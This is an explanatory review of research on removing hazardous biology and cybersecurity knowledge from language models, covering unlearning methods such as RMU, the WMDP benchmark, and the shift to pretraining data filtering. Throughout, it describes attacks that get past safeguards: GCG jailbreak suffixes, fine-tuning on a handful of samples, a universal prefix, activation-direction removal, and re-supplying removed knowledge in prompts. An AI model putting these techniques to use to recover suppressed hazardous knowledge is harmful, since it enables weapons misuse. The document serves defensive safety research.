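# From unlearning to pretraining data filtering: how AI developers changed their approach to hazardous knowledge, 2024–2026

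## Two ways to remove hazardous knowledge, and why unlearning was tried first

Large language models learn from internet text, some of which would help someone grow a dangerous virus or break into a computer network. AI developers and academic researchers have tried two ways of dealing with this. *Unlearning* changes a finished model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that the model no longer shows the chosen knowledge. *Pretraining data filtering* removes text on the chosen topics before training starts, so that the model doesn't learn from it. Researchers favoured unlearning in early 2024, but from 2025 attention moved to filtering, largely because of doubts about whether unlearning had removed the knowledge from the weights.

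### What training leaves in a model

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is *pretraining*, which adjusts the model's weights, batch by batch, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a body of text. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual size of that text at trillions of tokens crawled from the internet. Some developers end pretraining with a shorter stage on specialist and high-quality text, which they call annealing or midtraining.

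The next stage is *fine-tuning*, a much smaller round of training on chosen examples, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Fine-tuning changes how a model behaves more readily than what it knows. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that it usually adds a thin "wrapper" over unchanged capabilities, and that a little further training on the right task revives them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting that passage.

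Refusal training is fine-tuning of this kind. A chat model declines to help with a nerve agent because its developer trained it to decline, but it still has the chemistry it learned in pretraining. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, asked Yi-34B, an openly available chat model, one hazardous biology question and one hazardous cybersecurity question, and it refused both. They then ran GCG, an automated search for a string of nonsense that, when added to a question, makes the model start its reply with an answer. Fewer than 50 steps of search were enough for each question. Two questions are a small sample, but they show that the answers were in the weights and that a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) could extract them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, add other ways past refusal training,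 including long prompts full of bad examples and fine-tuning on a handful of samples.

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a *closed-weight* model keeps the weights and sells access through an interface, so it can screen what goes in and what comes out. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight* model. Nobody screens its inputs or outputs, the developer can't recall the copies, and users can train away the refusals. O'Brien and colleagues call this freedom to modify the defining challenge of open-weight safety, and they say open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones in capability. Safeguards that leave the knowledge in the model give a closed model weak protection and an open model almost none, which is why removing the knowledge itself was appealing.

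### Two remedies and one standard

Both methods require someone to separate a *forget domain*, the knowledge to remove, from a *retain domain*, the knowledge to keep. Łucki and colleagues give enhanced pandemic pathogens as an example of the first and general biology as an example of the second. The boundary falls within a single subject, and much of the knowledge near it is dual-use, because the same laboratory technique can help make a vaccine or a weapon. In practice, researchers represent each domain with a collection of texts, a forget set and a retain set, and hope that the method generalises from the texts to the domain.

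The standard test for unlearning comes from older research on image classifiers and similar small models. It compares the altered model with a new one trained from scratch on the original data minus the unwanted part. Unlearning succeeds if the two models behave alike, and its purpose is to get that result for less money than retraining.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, an early case for applying unlearning to language models, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) pointed out that retraining such a model was too expensive even to obtain the comparison this standard requires. They settled for a looser goal, that the model's replies to unwanted prompts should differ as much as possible from the unwanted replies, while its replies to ordinary prompts stay close to the original model's. A nonsensical or blank reply to an unwanted prompt was acceptable. This goal is much easier to test because it needs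 only the model's outputs, but for the same reason a model can meet it while retaining the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger wrote down a stricter one. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if

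$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words: had the organisation started in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. If they would be, some trace of the answer remains, and in principle somebody can dig it out.

A model retrained from scratch without the fact passes this test automatically, provided the rest of the corpus gives no clue to it. Pretraining data filtering produces the same kind of model when the filter catches everything. So researchers were judging unlearning against the results of perfect filtering, at a time when they had hardly any filtered models to examine.

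### The case against filtering in 2024

Researchers in 2023 and 2024 knew that filtering gives the ideal result by construction, but they thought it would be too expensive or too difficult. Deeb and Roger wrote that filtering out dangerous knowledge and rerunning pretraining "is impractical given the size of the pretraining datasets". Łucki and colleagues thought it "nearly impossible" to remove all the dangerous text from such large corpora. Yao and colleagues called retraining prohibitively expensive and added that the training corpus is often inaccessible, which was true for anyone outside the company that had assembled it.

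Earlier experience with filters also gave developers reason to doubt filtering. They had tried for years to remove toxic and abusive text from web corpora, and O'Brien and colleagues list the problems: high direct costs, classifier errors, lower-quality datasets, text in more languages than the filters could handle, and cultural bias in what was flagged. Harm also depends on context, which a filter can't judge from a passage alone. For example, a passage on how a virus spreads through the air could appear in a public-health manual or in instructions for causing harm.

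Unlearning, by comparison, seemed to need little computation. Yao and colleagues estimated that it took about as much as light fine-tuning, and reported better alignment results than reinforcement learning from human feedback (the standard way to train a model towards replies that people prefer) with 2% of the computing time. It needed only examples of what to remove. A developer who defined the forget domain badly could also go back to the original model and unlearn again, whereas one who filtered badly would have to repeat pretraining. Unlearning was commercially attractive too, because one pretraining run could yield both a model with the hazardous knowledge and one without it, while filtering would take two runs. Li and colleagues proposed that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for customers whose identity and purpose it had verified, such as biosecurity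 researchers.

The cost argument against filtering was weaker than it looked because it treated two cases as one. Retraining an existing model is prohibitively expensive, but a developer building a new model has to pay for pretraining anyway, so filtering adds only the computation needed to sort the text. Deeb and Roger did not estimate that amount when they gave their verdict, and in August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that it was less than 1% of the computation used in training. Still, the judgement made sense for many of these researchers. Academic groups in Zurich, Princeton or Harvard had no new model to plan, so they worked with other people's finished models, using a method that could run on a few graphics processors.

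### WMDP, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Unlearning researchers also needed a way to measure hazardous knowledge, but nobody wanted to publish a test of bioweapons knowledge. Governments and AI companies had tests that outsiders could not use. In March 2024 Li and more than fifty co-authors, a consortium of academics and technical consultants, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, citing the White House Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence as a motive. According to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, the first release had 4,157 questions. The final version has 3,668, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry.

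The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They are closely related to it but don't contain it, on the assumption that a model that cannot answer them cannot answer more dangerous ones either. A typical biology question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Experts flagged anything they thought sensitive, and for biology and chemistry two further experts checked every question. This process removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept private and used to test the proxy. A model's accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks more dangerous factual knowledge, but little evidence of whether a person using a model could carry out an attack, which also takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

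Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, which is the score an unlearning method aims for. The software takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability (A, B, C or D) as its answer, regardless of what the model would say in conversation, so a model cannot lower its score by refusing. GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 82.2% on biology, 55.3% on cybersecurity and 64.7% on chemistry.

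People and models can do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and discarded the 405 of 1,273 items that all three got right, leaving 868. If the models had been guessing randomly and independently, all three would have been right on only about 20. A model that knows no virology could therefore score in the forties on this part of the test.

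A *cloze*, or completion, test closes most of this gap. The software attaches one answer at a time to the question and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer as a continuation, correcting for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. Because the four options never appear together, the model can't compare them to spot the odd one out and must have some knowledge of the fact itself. O'Brien and colleagues could convert 1,076 of the biology questions to this form; the rest, of the "all of the above" sort, make no sense without the list. The choice of format matters when comparing unlearning with filtering, because a method can look better on one format and worse on the other.

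Despite its faults, WMDP became the common benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still tests its unlearning method on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, and it aims to outperform a method that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark.

### RMU

That method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. To see what it improved on, consider the simplest way to unlearn, which is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the model's error on a text by small steps. *Gradient ascent* takes the same steps in the opposite direction and raises it:

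$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_t}\,\ell(h_{\theta_t}(x), y),$$

where $\ell$ is the error of the model $h_{\theta_t}$ on an unwanted example $(x, y)$ and $\lambda$ is the size of the step. Yao and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.3 billion weights. After about 200 batches the error on harmful text had shot up, and the model went on giving harmful replies all the same. After about 1,000 batches it answered harmful prompts with blank space or gibberish, and it talked nonsense in reply to ordinary questions too. Their full method adds terms to hold the ordinary behaviour in place, but the difficulty is general. Making a model forget is easy, and making it forget only one thing is hard.

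RMU leaves the model's outputs alone and works on its *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token and hands on to the next layer. Li and colleagues choose one fairly early layer $\ell$. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on two objectives at once. Before training they draw a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, which then stays fixed, and they choose a scaling number $c$. On text from the forget set, the *forget loss* is the squared distance between the trained copy's activations and the scaled random vector, averaged over the $L_f$ tokens of the text:

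$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

On text from the retain set, the *retain loss* is the squared distance between the trained copy's activations and those of the frozen original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

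Training minimises $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ weights the retain term. After training, the chosen layer responds to hazardous text by outputting a large vector unrelated to the text, which is of little use to the later layers. Its output for ordinary text is roughly unchanged.

The first release of the method, called CUT, steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, such as someone who had never studied virology. Li and colleagues then found that the effect came from making the activations larger, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one, which worked as well.

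Training is brief and changes only three layers ($\ell$ and the two before it). Li and colleagues searched over runs of 150 to 500 updates. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights, they set $\ell = 7$, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$, so the loss weights squared drift on retain text 1,200 times as heavily as an equal squared miss on forget text. The forget set for biology consisted of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the one for cybersecurity consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The training data did not include the questions themselves. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computer science, but RMU performed worse with them, apparently because training on text so close to the forget domain restored the knowledge that the other half of the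 loss was removing.

They applied RMU to three models. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, measures the general knowledge that unlearning should leave intact. MT-Bench is a conversation test in which GPT-4 grades the replies.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
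| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

No other method came close to RMU. The method of Yao and colleagues, which Li and colleagues adapted to Zephyr-7B, lowered the biology score only to 59.5% and ruined the model's ability to converse, with an MT-Bench score of 1.00. Two methods from image classification lowered the biology score further, to 43.8% and 50.2%, but lost 7 and 17 points on MMLU. RMU understandably impressed people because it brought hazardous knowledge close to the level of guessing while lowering general knowledge by one or two points.

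RMU did the most damage to subjects close to the hazardous knowledge it targeted, a pattern not visible in the MMLU average. Yi-34B's score on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory and harmless, dropped from 57.2% to 22.3%, worse than guessing. Its computer security score dropped from 84% to 46%, while its college biology score fell only about five points. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU unlearns too much. They did not apply it to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general capabilities.

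Scores as low as 31% on the biology questions are also odd. A model that knew no virology but could still read could get 46% by always picking the longest answer. A model that scores well below that has probably lost its ability to understand the questions as well as its knowledge of the facts, as one would expect if the text itself triggers the noise. It seems more likely that the text disrupts the model than that the model lacks the knowledge, though the scores alone cannot prove this.

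Li and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was gone. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and the researchers concluded that RMU does more than mask the information. They also ran GCG against the unlearned Yi-34B with the same two questions as before, and after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a high-end processor the model was still producing gibberish. But they conceded that a method which alters three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", so they tried fine-tuning.

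For this test they used Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr, and the first release of their method. They unlearned cybersecurity and then trained the model on the cybersecurity forget set until its error stopped falling. Its score on WMDP-Cyber recovered. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU cannot prevent fine-tuning from restoring the knowledge, and so does not remove the risk from open-weight models. They said they had designed it for closed models, where the company can unlearn as the last step before serving and no outsider changes the weights afterwards. For open-weight models they claimed only that unlearning stops people from misusing a model as released, and they left *relearning*, the recovery of removed knowledge by further training, to future work.

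The test was inconclusive because the text that restored the score was the forget set, which was full of the material that unlearning had targeted, so the model might have learned the subject again. Later in 2024, other researchers restored the knowledge using text that could not have taught it.

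## 2024: fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back

When an unlearned model's score rises after fine-tuning, either the knowledge was still in the weights and unlearning only kept the model from using it, or the model learned it again from the fine-tuning text. Only the first case is evidence against unlearning, because no method is expected to stop a model from learning what it is later taught. Even a model retrained from scratch without any virology would learn some if it were fine-tuned on a virology textbook.

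The fine-tuning text can show whether a recovered score reflects hidden knowledge or new learning. If the text covers the same ground as the test, like the forget set that Li and colleagues used on their own model, both explanations remain possible. A quick recovery suggests hidden knowledge, but Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline for how quick it must be to rule out new learning. If the score recovers after fine-tuning on another subject, the knowledge was hidden, because the model can't have learned the answers from that text. The same is true of fine-tuning on facts from the forget domain, as long as they give no clue to the facts in the test.

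### The Harry Potter model

An early warning came from work on a harmless subject, the Harry Potter novels. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model, forget the books. They replaced the books' distinctive names and terms with generic ones and fine-tuned the model on the altered text. They acknowledged that their tests were limited. They thought that checking an unlearned model was adversarial, much like jailbreaking, so they released theirs for other people to attack.

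Lynch, Guo and colleagues surveyed seventeen earlier papers for *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (February 2024) and found only one that used fine-tuning to test whether removed knowledge came back. Most had checked only that the model did badly on the domain it was meant to forget and well elsewhere.

Eldan and Russinovich had measured success with a score called Familiarity. The model continues a passage about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 grades the continuation. A continuation earns one point if it includes names or details unique to the books, a fifth of a point if it includes only elements typical of them, such as wizards, and otherwise nothing. The unlearned model's average was 77% below the original's.

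Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on sentences from the first three novels. With 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, its Familiarity came close to the original model's usual level, though it still trailed a copy of the original that had received the same training. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because those three books contain the answers to some of the test prompts, such as "Harry Potter's friends are ...". Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) later raised this objection in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. The grading scheme also gives full marks for any name from the books, which is bound to favour a model just trained on thousands of sentences full of them.

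A simpler test gave stronger evidence against the unlearning. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions about the series and put them to both models without further training or any Harry Potter text as context, so whatever the unlearned model knew came from its weights. It did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions, and most of the gap between the models disappeared on questions with two options. Linear probes also recovered the answers to easier questions as accurately from the unlearned model's activations as from the original's, with a small gap on harder ones.

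This is probably because Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid the books' vocabulary when it continued a story. Familiarity measures that vocabulary, but the model doesn't need it to answer "B" to a multiple-choice question. The model had also lost Familiarity with related subjects that nobody wanted removed, including English mythology and the making of the films.

### Related text without the answers

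Hu and colleagues, whose work first circulated in mid-2024, designed their experiments to distinguish relearning from learning. The fine-tuning text could be related to a test question but could not contain its answer. They took this text from either part of the forget set or public information on the same topic.

Hu and colleagues' cleanest experiment uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. They started with Phi-1.5, a small model that had learned the whole benchmark, and used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on text that mentioned only one book by each author and asked it for the author's other books. One of these authors, the novelist Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Given the first title and asked for another, the original model produced *Le Petit Sultan* and the unlearned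 one produced "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on text that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, the model produced *Le Petit Sultan* again.

To check whether the unlearned model could have worked the title out from the fine-tuning text, Hu and colleagues gave the same text to a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU. That copy recovered no titles at any of the four points where they tested it, while the unlearned model succeeded in 10% to 40% of cases at the same points. The sample was small, with only ten authors, but the difference indicates that the missing titles were still in the unlearned model's weights.

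The success rate exceeded 70% after light unlearning and fell as unlearning continued. More fine-tuning didn't always help the attacker, because past a certain point the model began to make up titles that resembled the one in its training text, such as "Promise by the River Algiers".

They ran a similar test on Harry Potter. They fine-tuned an unlearned Llama-2 model on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, then asked it ten questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. The success rate again passed 70% when unlearning had been light.

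In another Harry Potter experiment, the model recovered exact wording, which is harder to explain as something it learned during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that GPT-4 had written. Those facts contained none of the excerpt's text, so they could not have taught the model its wording. The researchers tested the model by giving it the first half of each of fifteen short passages and measuring how closely its continuation matched Rowling's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.84 after memorising the excerpt, 0.19 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 0.78 after fine-tuning on the general facts. With four other unlearning methods, fine-tuning raised the score from between 0.01 and 0.23 to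 between 0.44 and 0.72.

The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. The experiment used five methods to unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material from two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. The models were then fine-tuned on general paragraphs that GPT had written from public articles, after a check that no paragraph directly answered a test question. The test consisted of 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed, and a language model graded each written answer from 1 to 10.

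| Model | Original | After unlearning (five methods) | After fine-tuning on public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 5.92 | 1.06 to 2.19 | 4.97 to 6.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.69 | 1.00 to 2.61 | 3.03 to 4.00 |

The recovery looks complete, but the grades measure how relevant and useful an answer seems rather than whether it is correct. In one example, the original Zephyr opened by declining to help and still received an 8. The unlearned model answered the same question in broken English, so part of the rise from 1 to 6 may reflect a return to ordinary sentences. The model could also have learned something new about influenza from the general articles on it. To rule this out with a control like the one for TOFU would have required a capable model that had never read any virology. The WMDP result is therefore consistent with hidden knowledge, and it is persuasive together with the experiments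 on TOFU and the novel, but it wouldn't be conclusive alone.

Hu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on related text can restore unlearned knowledge because most unlearning methods lower the probability of each word given the words before it, but leave the associations between words intact. Restoring the first half of an association therefore brings back the second. They tested this by having Llama-2-7B memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark", then unlearn them until it never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared. The retrained model produced the pair in 100% of tests when it had occurred seven times in the original lists, 97% when it had occurred five times, 23% when it had occurred three times, and 0% when it had occurred once.

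Fine-tuning on lists of women's names, which are related to the target text but never mention Anthony, brought the pair back 20% of the time, and fine-tuning on gibberish did so 9% of the time. Apparently, almost any further training undoes some of the suppression, and training on text close to the target undoes more.

These experiments mostly tested gradient ascent and related methods. Hu and colleagues also tested RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. They could easily restore the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but couldn't get it to complete sentences on the unlearned topics. This left some room to think that RMU, the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, was harder to reverse than the others.

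### RMU against ordinary safety training

In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues tested whether RMU is any better than teaching a model to refuse. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. They trained the second with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent. They trained the third with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard safety-training technique, to prefer one of eighty stock refusals to the correct answer.

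All three models scored between 27.9% and 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions, against 64.4% for the original. A model trained only to refuse can therefore score like one whose biology knowledge has been removed. WMDP ignores refusals and reads only the probabilities of the four answer letters, but DPO lowered the probability of the correct letter too. Its training examples were multiple-choice questions, and the answer it steered the model away from included that letter. RMU's one clear advantage at this stage was that it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only one point, compared with six for NPO and more than eight for DPO.

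Łucki and colleagues then tried to get the knowledge back. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the biology questions.

| Treatment | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten samples of general biology | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on five samples of hazardous text | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
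| Adding one fixed prefix to every question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The two fine-tuning rows use different data and are easy to confuse. The ten-sample results, which people usually cite, come from fine-tuning on WMDP's retain set, general biology papers chosen to exclude the hazardous topics. The five-sample results come from fine-tuning on the forget set, the hazardous papers themselves. For NPO and DPO, the samples were multiple-choice questions written from those papers.

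Łucki and colleagues call the ten samples "unrelated", which is a slight overstatement because general biology is the field closest to the forget domain. (They also fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which overlap with it much less, but the ten-sample percentages are for biology.) Even so, RMU's score rose by almost 32 points on a test of 1,273 questions, which means about 400 more correct answers. Ten harmless samples can't have taught the model 400 facts about dangerous pathogens, so they can only have stopped it from suppressing knowledge it already had.

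Fine-tuning on five hazardous papers would, on its own, be weaker evidence that the knowledge was still in the models, because they could have learned it from the papers. Compared with the harmless text in the ten-sample row, the hazardous text worked about as well for RMU and worse for NPO. The comparison is rough because the numbers of samples differ, but if the models had been learning virology from the papers, the hazardous text should have helped more. A thousand samples of general biology restored all three models completely.

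The result may also explain why RMU worked less well when Li and colleagues used harmless biology as its retain set, because training on a little ordinary biology is enough to switch off the suppression.

The tests in the bottom two rows largely avoid the objection that the model learned something from fine-tuning, because they involved no training. In the first, Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found the average difference at each layer, and removed that direction from the unlearned model's activations as it ran. RMU's score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original's. A single direction per layer could not hold the answers to a thousand questions. The original model had helped supply these directions, but the score still reached 52.5% to 54.6% when they derived them from the RMU model alone.

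They also found and deleted the weights most responsible for the drop in hazardous knowledge. For RMU, deleting these weights, 0.9% of the total, raised the score to 54.0%. Deleting weights adds no knowledge to a model, so the knowledge must have been in the other 99.1%.

The fixed prefix is the most worrying result for a company that keeps its weights private, which is the setting Li and colleagues designed RMU for. An attacker needs access to the weights to find the prefix, but anyone who can send the model text can then use it. Li and colleagues had tried the GCG search against RMU without success. Łucki and colleagues changed the search's objective, tuned it on six questions, and found a prefix that worked across the benchmark.

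They argue that RMU fails because it acts like a switch. Certain words trigger the noise, which then spoils everything that follows in the prompt. When they disguised those words in the questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. This is good evidence that hazardous text was disrupting the model while the knowledge remained, as RMU's strangely low scores had suggested.

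Li and colleagues had looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes and found almost none. Łucki and colleagues got a similar result when they decoded answers from RMU's intermediate layers, with the best layer scoring 31.8%. Deeb and Roger explain that such tests mislead because RMU adds noise to the activations that a probe reads, so the probe finds nothing even though the weights still hold the facts.

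NPO withstood most of these attacks better than the other two methods, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of "deep unlearning" in it. Some of that may instead be general damage to the model, which lost six points on MMLU. Fine-tuning on a thousand samples of harmless biology still undid the unlearning.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

A model fine-tuned on general biology might pick up hints about pathogens or infer facts about them, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that rules this out. They collected independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help a model guess the others. They made the model unlearn all of these facts, fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Because the fine-tuning data comes from the unlearned domain, it should reverse any general tendency to suppress such facts, but it can't teach the model the ones in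 the test.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose a model knows the years of many historical events, and a developer makes it unlearn 500 of them. A tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on the dates of 400 of these events, then asks it about the other 100, with four years to choose from for each. Before the fine-tuning, the model gets 28 right, about what it would get by guessing. Afterwards it gets 70 right, while the original model gets 79 right after the same fine-tuning.

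Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If unlearning had erased the 100 test dates, the model would still be guessing after fine-tuning and would get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 4.3$. A score of 70 is more than ten standard deviations above that. Fine-tuning on the 400 dates may have got the model answering questions about dates again, but what it knew about the other 100 must already have been in its weights.

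The same argument can be put in terms of mutual information, which Deeb and Roger use to define complete removal. Let $Y$ be the answers to the test questions, $T$ the facts used for fine-tuning and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Everything the attacker has to work with is $T$ and $U(\theta)$, and

$$I(T, U(\theta);\,Y) = I(T;\,Y) + I(U(\theta);\,Y \mid T).$$

If the facts are independent, the first term on the right is zero. A score well above chance means that the left side is greater than zero, so the second term, the information about the answers that the weights supply, must also be greater than zero.

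Deeb and Roger report a *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. In the example it is 70/79, or 89%. Both models need the same fine-tuning because practice with the question format improves any model's score a little, and the division cancels out that gain. The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge the attacker recovers, since it counts lucky guesses. A model that could recall none of the facts would still get 25/79, or 32%, by guessing. If a model that scores 70 can recall 60 of the facts and guesses the other 40, while the original can recall 72 and guesses 28, the share of knowledge recovered is 60/72, or 83%.

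They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with three kinds of unlearning: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retain text, and training on wrong answers. Three of their datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, and WMDP. Many WMDP questions draw on the same fact, so they kept only 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. In each dataset they fine-tuned on 628 facts and tested on 157. They unlearned from plain sentences and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed by impairing the model's performance on only one format.

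The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three datasets when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, fine-tuning recovered most of the dates. They also fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the knowledge it had lost.

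Deeb and Roger checked whether their test gave false positives and whether it could detect hidden knowledge. For the first check, they invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned a model that had never seen any of them on four-fifths of the list. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not far above guessing. For the second, they taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some of them while still giving others. Accuracy on the withheld birth years fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on part of them brought it back to 83% on the rest. Fine-tuning also overcame RepNoise, one of the methods built to resist it, once they searched widely enough for training settings.

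A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts might not uncover the others, and the test would miss them. The test also works only for facts, because nobody can split an ability like writing code into independent pieces. Much of a model's danger in cybersecurity comes from such skills.

The invented birthdays were the exception. The model had learned them by fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning, since no pretraining text contained them. RMU again failed to remove them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the birthdays came back as well. A reviewer then asked whether any names appeared twice in the list, and a few did, with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger replaced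 the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared.

They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially than facts from pretraining and are easier to remove. They tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, so this is tentative. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then remove them, make unlearning look more robust than it is for hazardous knowledge, which models learn in pretraining.

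## Mid to late 2024: the argument that even perfect removal is not enough

The fine-tuning experiments showed that gradient ascent, RMU and the other methods tested left knowledge in the weights, but a better method might remove it. In June 2024, nine researchers at Google DeepMind published *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes et al., 2024), which raised an objection that applies to any method. It assumes that a developer can remove knowledge perfectly, and argues that a user could still put it back by writing it in the prompt. This requires no fine-tuning or access to the weights, so it threatens closed models as well as open ones. The paper is short and reports no experiments, so its conclusion depends entirely on its premises.

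### Tigers, zebras and bombs

Shumailov and colleagues' argument applies to unlearning for content regulation, not for privacy. When the goal is privacy, a developer removes a person's records and must ensure that the model behaves as if it had never seen them, whatever users type into it later. In content regulation, the developer wants the model to be unable to do something, such as help with bioweapons. Success then depends on what the model does in use, which depends on more than its weights.

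They define knowledge as any information available to the model, whether it is stored in the weights during training, supplied by the user in the prompt, or retrievable from elsewhere. Unlearning changes only the weights. The prompt matters because of *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to do a task from a description without having been trained on it. They consider this ability ubiquitous but acknowledge that a description isn't enough for every task.

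The remaining premise is that forbidden knowledge is built from permitted parts. In the paper's example, a model knows six basic features, or "axioms": ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. It combines them into concepts, or "theorems". Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer forbids tigers and completely removes the concept. The model still knows what a cat is, and it needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but that would weaken the model's knowledge of zebras.

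Shumailov and colleagues call this *ununlearning*, and they define it as using in-context learning to give a model "previously removed or never learned knowledge". If $\hat{X}$ is the forbidden knowledge, $M$ the original model and $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning, they claim that

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}).$$

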